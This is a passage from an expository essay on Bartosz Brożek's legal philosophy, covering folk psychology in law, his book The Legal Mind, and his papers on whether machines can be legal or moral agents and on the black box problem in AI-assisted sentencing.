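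He was also cautious about using brain scans to find out what people intend. If police officers react strongly to photographs of black people, a scan cannot show whether the cause is prejudice or memories of difficult experiences on patrol. People's actions are often the only evidence of what they agreed to.

Brożek and Hage see the same difficulty throughout the law. Legal concepts such as intent and guilt are refined from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and free will. If folk psychology is wrong about why people act, laws that rely on it may not influence them as lawmakers expect. But people have to understand a law to follow it, and few would understand one written in neuroscientific terms. Brożek and Hage leave this tension unresolved and expect it to be productive.

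### *The Legal Mind*

After studying the people whom the law governs in these projects, Brożek turned to lawyers in *The Legal Mind*. The book came out in Polish in 2018 as *Umysł prawniczy*. Cambridge University Press published the English version online in November 2019 and in print in 2020.

The public summary of *The Architecture of the Legal Mind*, a related grant from the National Science Centre, begins with the contradictions between theories of legal thinking. Some scholars say that judges decide on a hunch, others that they deduce decisions from rules, and others that they reach decisions through argument. Brożek hypothesises that legal thinking combines intuition, imagination and language (which the summary calls "theorising"). If so, each of the rival theories may describe part of it.

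In *Brożek Bartosz. Umysł prawniczy*, a review of the Polish edition, Krzyžanková (2022) explains the three mechanisms in detail. Intuition is fast, automatic and unconscious. Its suggestions come from experience, especially of situations that recurred or aroused strong emotions, although they seem to come from nowhere. Intuition is therefore fairly reliable in familiar cases, but less so in unusual ones or when the problem calls for formal logic or statistics. When it fails, a person who has struggled with a problem for some time may have an insight, a sudden answer that depends on seeing the problem in a new way.

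Imagination, or mental simulation, links intuition with language. A lawyer who pictures a situation can trigger new intuitions about it and understand the words that describe it. Simulation works best for concrete language. To understand abstract language, which is typical of legal texts, people have to relate the words to other words, and that usually takes conscious interpretation.

Brożek's discussion of legal language starts from a 1951 article by the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross. Ross imagined a tribe who say that anyone who breaks certain taboos is "tû-tû" and must be purified. The word refers to nothing, and the tribe could just as well say that anyone who breaks the taboos must be purified. Ross thought that legal terms such as "ownership" work in the same way. Brożek replies that such terms, besides shortening the rules, give lawyers a developed way of thinking about a problem,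 and that the theories lawyers build with them become part of the law.

Brożek illustrates the book mostly with decisions of courts in English-speaking countries and of the EU's Court of Justice, but his account also applies to the custody dispute he discussed with Mateja. Suppose two separated parents both want their daughter to live with them, and the father is about to move to another city. The judge feels at once that the girl should stay with her mother. Brożek offers six principles for thinking well about such a case. The judge should have trained her intuition on many earlier cases (the principle of experience), and she should check it consciously, particularly if this family is unusual (the principle of caution).

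The judge then applies the principle of exemplification by imagining the girl's ordinary week in each home. Following the principle of variation, she changes some details and considers whether she would still feel the same way if the girl were fourteen instead of four, or if the mother were the one moving.

The legal standard, "the good of the child", is too abstract to call up any one picture. The judge has to interpret it through earlier judgments and through what developmental psychologists say about children. She should look for a reading that also works in other cases, rather than invent an exception for this one (the principle of unification), and she should work out the best argument for the father (the principle of contrast). In *Structure*, a chapter of the book, Brożek (2019) describes legal thinking as a combination of top-down and bottom-up problem-solving. Here the judge works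 down from the standard and up from the details of the girl's life.

These principles do not define a good outcome. For that, Brożek describes several ideal judges, including a Kantian, a Benthamite and a legal positivist, who would apply different ideas of justice. In the grant summary he adds another standard, ecological rationality, by which people are rational if their decisions, especially intuitive ones, fit the surrounding social structure well. This seems too weak on its own, because a judge's hunches could fit an unjust institution well.

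The publisher's selection of favourable comments printed with the paperback of Brożek's *The Legal Mind* includes a review by Luca Siliquini-Cinelli in *The Edinburgh Law Review*, which credits Brożek with an original analysis in a crowded field. Hage also recommends the book there, as does Giovanni Sartor, whose logic Brożek had simplified in his earlier work.

Krzyžanková's review is more useful because she also disagrees with him. She accepts most of his claims as well supported by evidence, and thinks he convincingly refutes the idea that lawyers decide purely rationally and objectively. She also likes that he makes it possible to test old speculations about legal interpretation. Her smaller complaints are that he misreads the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer on dialogue and neglects Charles Sanders Peirce, who had described hypotheses arriving in a flash of insight.

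Krzyžanková objects mainly to Brożek's treatment of language. He writes that societies without language already had social rules, and that their members had "conceptual maps" of how to behave. She doubts that anyone can have such maps, or perhaps think at all, without language, and says he never makes clear what he counts as language. She adds that lawyers get much of their experience by reading and hearing about cases, so their intuitions come at least partly from language.

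The first doubt also applies to the account in *Rule-Following*, in which people follow rudimentary rules before they have language. Brożek could reply that infants and animals sort things into kinds without words, which may be all that imitation requires. The point about lawyers is harder to dismiss. He can still distinguish intuition, which is fast and unconscious, from language, which is often slow and deliberate. But if judges learn their intuitions largely from texts, those intuitions are not an independent check on what the texts have taught them.

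## Machines as legal agents and decision-makers: the work with Marek Jakubiec

If lawyers take their ideas of intent and guilt from folk psychology, as Brożek believes, it matters whether people see machines as acting on beliefs and intentions. In 2017 he and Marek Jakubiec asked whether an autonomous machine could be a legal agent, meaning that the machine, rather than its maker or owner, would be legally responsible for what it did. In 2023 they and two colleagues asked whether courts should accept decisions from an AI system that nobody can fully explain.

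Jakubiec works at the Jagiellonian University and was in the same department as Brożek when they wrote the first paper. He mainly studies legal concepts and how the mind handles them. In *Metaphors, law and artefacts* (2017), he approached them through conceptual metaphor, which Brożek had used to explain mathematics. Jakubiec later complained that scholars rarely discuss legal concepts as mental constructs, although any theory of how lawyers think depends on what concepts are. He considers the mental level the deepest at which to explain legal concepts, but does not want such explanations to replace legal history or analytical philosophy.

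Jakubiec's later work is also close to Brożek's. *Metaphorical Simulation and Legal Reasoning* (Jakubiec 2023) deals with mental simulation, one of the three mechanisms in Brożek's *The Legal Mind*. *Between Legal Philosophy and Cognitive Science* (Jakubiec 2022) covers the dispute between scholars who expect cognitive science to revolutionise law and those who think it has nothing to offer.

### Restrictivism and permissivism

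Brożek and Jakubiec (2017), in *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, call a machine autonomous if it responds to its surroundings in a timely way, controls its own actions, pursues goals and runs continuously. This definition is undemanding, and they want their conclusion to hold for every machine that meets it.

They begin by rejecting two extreme views. Restrictivists say that no machine can ever be legally responsible, because responsibility requires something that machines lack, such as free will or consciousness. Permissivists say that the law is a flexible tool and that lawmakers can make anything a legal person, even a stone or a comet. There is some historical support for the permissivist view. Legal systems have denied slaves and children the status of persons, and New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. But the river is a weak precedent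 for responsibility, since a country can give a river rights without holding it responsible for harm.

Brożek and Jakubiec challenge restrictivism with an argument from Jaap Hage, who later edited *Law and Mind* with Brożek. Hage thinks intention and free will are things people attribute to one another, not things that exist independently of human minds. People normally assume that someone acted freely and on purpose unless they learn, for instance, that someone else forced him. If responsibility among humans depends on attribution, people could in principle attribute it to machines too.

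Hage made this argument in the same special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Brożek, Hage and Bipin Indurkhya's *Introduction to the special issue on machine law* (2017) sets out three positions on whether machines could be legal agents. Everyone agrees that lawmakers could make machines legal agents, but they dispute whether this would work or do any good.

Hage judges the question purely by consequences. In his view, holding a machine responsible makes sense if it has good effects, such as improving how that machine or others behave in future. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant also judge by consequences, but they expect the disadvantages to outweigh the benefits. They worry that people harmed by an "electronic person" would find it hard to hold it to account, as has happened with other new kinds of legal person. They compare it with investors under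 investment treaties, who can hold the other party to account under a treaty without being accountable under it themselves.

Brożek and Jakubiec think both papers miss an obstacle. Even if making machines responsible would be useful, the law might not work in practice, because the people subject to it would not understand it.

### Laws that people can understand

Brożek and Jakubiec explain the obstacle with a distinction from the American jurist Roscoe Pound. Law in books consists of the rules stated in statutes and judgments, while law in action consists of the norms that courts actually enforce. A parliament could pass an act making robots responsible for their actions, but the act could remain only law in books.

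Brożek and Jakubiec show how much the law depends on folk psychology by imagining a country where the Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism wins an election. Eliminative materialists think that beliefs and intentions do not really exist, so the party removes them from the law. A crime now requires raised blood pressure in certain parts of the brain instead of intention or negligence. A rule exempting people with a raised level of the hormone oxytocin from liability replaces the rule on self-defence. Nobody could live by such a code, even if its science were flawless.

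This is a good argument against replacing folk psychology throughout the law, but it is less convincing against a single exception. If a new law required a fund held in a delivery robot's name to pay whenever the robot injured someone, people could easily understand the law while still thinking of the robot as an appliance. Brożek and Jakubiec's own example of law that people struggle to follow is tax law, which the authorities enforce all the time.

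They could reply that the fund only pays compensation and that nobody would really be holding the robot responsible. That seems right, but it limits their conclusion to responsibility that involves blame.

Corporations are the obvious precedent for an exception, since courts hold them liable although they have no minds. Brożek and Jakubiec answer that there is always a human being behind a corporation. If a patient catches an infection in hospital, it may be impossible to say who made the mistake, but somebody there did. Suing the hospital is simpler than finding that person, and the hospital usually has more money than its staff. Criminal law ties liability even more closely to individuals. They write that Germany does not prosecute legal persons, while France and Poland do so only if someone has identified the individual who committed the act on the company's behalf. The acts of an autonomous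 machine would be less directly connected to a person.

But how directly they lead back depends partly on the design. In the same special issue, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "Ethical Knob" for self-driving cars. The user would set it in advance to egoistic, impartial or altruistic, which would determine whom the car protects when it cannot avoid harming somebody. The user would then ultimately make the choice, and could also bear the criminal liability.

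### Mr Y

Brożek and Jakubiec conclude that everything depends on whether people can see a machine as a genuine agent. To test this, they ask the reader to imagine meeting Mr Y, an intelligent and likeable man who helps his friends and is good company. His hot-headed employer mistreats him, and the reader feels sorry for him, but then learns that he is an android. His algorithms calculate the right response to every social situation, imitate pain and sorrow, and hide how much better he is than humans at chess.

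Brożek and Jakubiec think most people would now treat Mr Y differently. We would stop pitying him, because he feels nothing, and stop being grateful for his help, because it required no sacrifice. We would blame him no more than we would blame a falling stone for hitting a passer-by. Other machines are even less like people than Mr Y is, so we would not pity, thank or blame them either.

Brożek and Jakubiec consider the objection that people readily see intentions in lifeless things. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people who watched a film of moving geometrical shapes described them as if they were acting on purpose. Brożek and Jakubiec reply that nobody still treats a triangle as a person after the film ends. They also cite a 2006 study in which older children were less inclined than younger ones to think of robots as alive. The robots in that study were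 made for entertainment, so the study is weak evidence about machines that can hold a conversation.

Brożek and Jakubiec present the conclusion as a description of how people currently think. They set no standard for what kind of being can be responsible, whereas a follower of Jeremy Bentham might require the ability to feel pain and pleasure, and a Kantian might require the ability to reason independently of emotion. They accept that folk psychology differs between cultures and changes over time, and that people used to treat rivers and volcanoes as taking part in social life. In 2017 they thought that robots might one day become full moral and legal agents, but that this was far off.

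Mr Y is only a thought experiment, and a descriptive claim needs evidence about what people actually think. Psychologists have since studied this directly. *The moral psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes intelligent machines as a fourth category in moral psychology, after humans, other animals and supernatural beings. If people come to think of machines this way, they will have options besides treating Mr Y as a man or as something like the car or iPhone that Brożek and Jakubiec compare him to.

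A review article with the same title, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, covers research on how far people see AIs as able to do right and wrong. This depends on several factors, including features of the AI and of the person judging it, so predicting one reaction for "most of us" is risky.

None of this refutes Brożek and Jakubiec, because someone can think that an AI did wrong without wanting a court to punish it. A better test would be to ask people about blame and punishment before and after they learn that someone like Mr Y is a machine.

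### Moral agency

Brożek returned to the subject with Bartosz Janik in *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents?* (2019), which is about morality instead of law. They start by observing that no human being could be a perfect Kantian or utilitarian. A machine could come closer, because it could apply abstract principles without being distracted.

But they think this would make it worse at taking part in human moral life, which relies on intuition and differs between communities. They set an internal and an external condition for moral agency and argue that existing machines meet neither. Machines fail the internal condition because emotions do not drive their behaviour. The external condition seems to be that people recognise the machine as a moral agent. The two conditions are connected, since a machine that can take part more fully in moral life is more likely to be recognised.

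This is more favourable to machines than the story of Mr Y, who loses his standing despite participating almost perfectly. The two papers are compatible if real participation requires real emotions, which Mr Y only imitates. The argument about abstract rules holds up less well today, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including people's moral intuitions and local customs, and so are not much like a machine that works through a list of Kantian principles. This doesn't settle whether they have anything like emotions.

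### Four problems in one black box

*The black box problem revisited* (2023), which Brożek wrote with Michał Furman, Jakubiec and Bartłomiej Kucharzyk, is about AI as a judge or a judge's assistant. The black box problem is the difficulty of knowing how or why an AI system reached a decision. Brożek and his colleagues argue that people use this name for four different problems.

| Problem | What bothers people | The authors' view |
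|---|---|---|
| Opacity | They cannot see exactly how the system reached its decision | Not a genuine problem |
| Strangeness | A machine is doing what only people seem able to do | Genuine and lasting |
| Unpredictability | The system produces answers they did not expect | Genuine, but manageable |
| Justification | The decision did not come from conscious reasoning | Disappears if reasons may come afterwards |

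Their main example is an algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. It learns from a huge database on earlier offenders, including their crimes, behaviour in prison and lives after release. The designers know that it looks for patterns, but not which pattern it used in a particular case. It might have found that highly intelligent offenders without a permanent job are more likely to reoffend, and recommended longer sentences for them.

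Brożek and his co-authors reply that a human judge is even more opaque than an algorithm. Psychologists are still trying to find out how the unconscious mind detects patterns, whereas we at least know how the algorithm does it.

The comparison describes judges' minds fairly, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. An offender sentenced to seven years wants to know why, and it doesn't help to be told that the system looks for patterns. Researchers still treat opacity as a problem to be solved. In June 2026, Nauka w Polsce's *Naukowcy opracowali metodę, która pozwala lepiej zrozumieć decyzje modeli AI* reported that a team from the Jagiellonian University and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics had developed a better way to explain the decisions of AI models that analyse images. According to the article, AI systems still usually work as black boxes, and it is hard to understand why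 they gave one result and not another. Brożek and his co-authors do accept that people affected by an algorithm should get a simplified description of how it works.

They take strangeness more seriously. People got used to electricity and cars, but neither ever did anything that folk psychology reserves for beings with minds and free will. They doubt that people who understand how an algorithm works will ever see it as really deciding anything. They are gloomier on this point than Brożek and Jakubiec were in 2017, and now call the necessary change in worldview "difficult if not impossible to imagine". If understanding an algorithm is what stops people from seeing it as a decision-maker, the simplified descriptions they recommend would, awkwardly, help to keep it strange.

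Unpredictability depends partly on what people expect. Nobody would question a very complicated AI system that only added numbers up to 100 and was always right. But courts would want AI to find patterns that people miss, and those are bound to be surprising. Brożek and his co-authors think people could accept a surprising decision if they knew roughly how the system worked and received a good justification.

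### Reasons after the decision

On the traditional view, a judge reasons first, and that reasoning justifies the decision. Brożek had argued in *The Legal Mind* that intuition usually comes first. He and his co-authors now conclude that a decision's justification depends on whether someone can defend it afterwards (ex post justification). If so, an algorithm's decision can be justified even though the algorithm never reasoned like a lawyer.

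They propose a system with two modules. The intuitive module uses machine learning to identify which decisions usually go with which kinds of case. The rational module uses a system of logic, perhaps the defeasible logic of Brożek's early work, and works backwards from the proposed decision to rules and facts that would support it. If it finds none, a feedback loop either rejects the decision and triggers another, or changes it and tries again.

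Suppose, with invented figures, that the law allows two to six years for a second burglary, and that a special rule raises the maximum to eight if the burglar was armed. The intuitive module proposes seven years for an unarmed man with no job. The rational module searches for a justification. The special rule would defeat the general one, but it doesn't apply because the man was unarmed. Seven years therefore exceeds the legal maximum of six, and the loop returns the case to the intuitive module, which proposes five years. The rational module can justify this by the earlier conviction and the general rule, so the court receives a sentence with reasons.

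Suppose a second man has the same record but a steady job, and the system gives him three years. The rational module can justify that decision too, by citing the same conviction and the same rule. Both justifications are legally sound, but neither mentions employment, which caused the difference between the two decisions. The loop catches decisions that nobody could defend, but it lets through a decision with a bad cause if the module can produce a respectable justification for it.

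In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, at least for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that humans can understand directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. With such a model, the first man's lawyer could see that unemployment had added two years and could challenge it.

Brożek and his co-authors reply that we should not demand more explanation from machines than from people, at least when the machines perform no worse. In sentencing, it is hard to say what performing worse would mean, because there is no agreed right answer to compare with. They also want to judge explanations by psychological criteria, such as understanding and trust. That seems risky, because people could trust a well-written justification without learning why the system chose a five-year sentence.

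The comparison with judges favours the machine in one respect, because an investigator can run the first man's case again and change only his job, which is impossible with a judge who has already decided. But this requires access to the system. In *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones*, Porębski (2024), who works in the same law faculty as Brożek, warns that a company may keep its decision rule secret for business reasons, so that outsiders cannot inspect even a simple and readable model. The comparison with human minds does not excuse this kind of opacity, which Porębski considers a particular danger in courts.

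EU law has no single standard of explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Brożek and colleagues point out that automated court decisions, where countries allow them at all, seem to fall under the ordinary rules of procedure. Those rules require the court to state the facts, the legal provisions and its answer to the parties' arguments. The rational module would suit this duty well.

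The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, goes further. As adopted, it gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover both the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, and a justification constructed afterwards would not be enough to explain the system's role. The Act applies in stages. In the University of Lodz interview *Is AI Above the Law?*, Dominik Lubasz calls the requirements for high-risk systems the Act's most challenging part and says they were due to start applying on 2 August 2026.

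### Since 2023

Brożek's three papers on machines predate current AI systems, but he has continued to discuss the subject in public. The programme for the 2025 Copernicus Festival, *Into the unknown*, listed him in the closing discussion on 25 May with Terry Sejnowski, who with Geoffrey Hinton created the Boltzmann machine, an early neural network. The topic was how AI could change the world and whether people are ready for it.

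Brożek's recent academic work returns to legal thinking in general. In *A disenchantment of legal concepts* (2025), he argues that legal scholars would understand more if they stopped worrying about what legal concepts are and concentrated on building, comparing and revising theories, which he thinks they already do. On that approach, lawyers might make more progress by comparing ways to deal with harm caused by machines than by asking whether a machine fits the concept of an agent.
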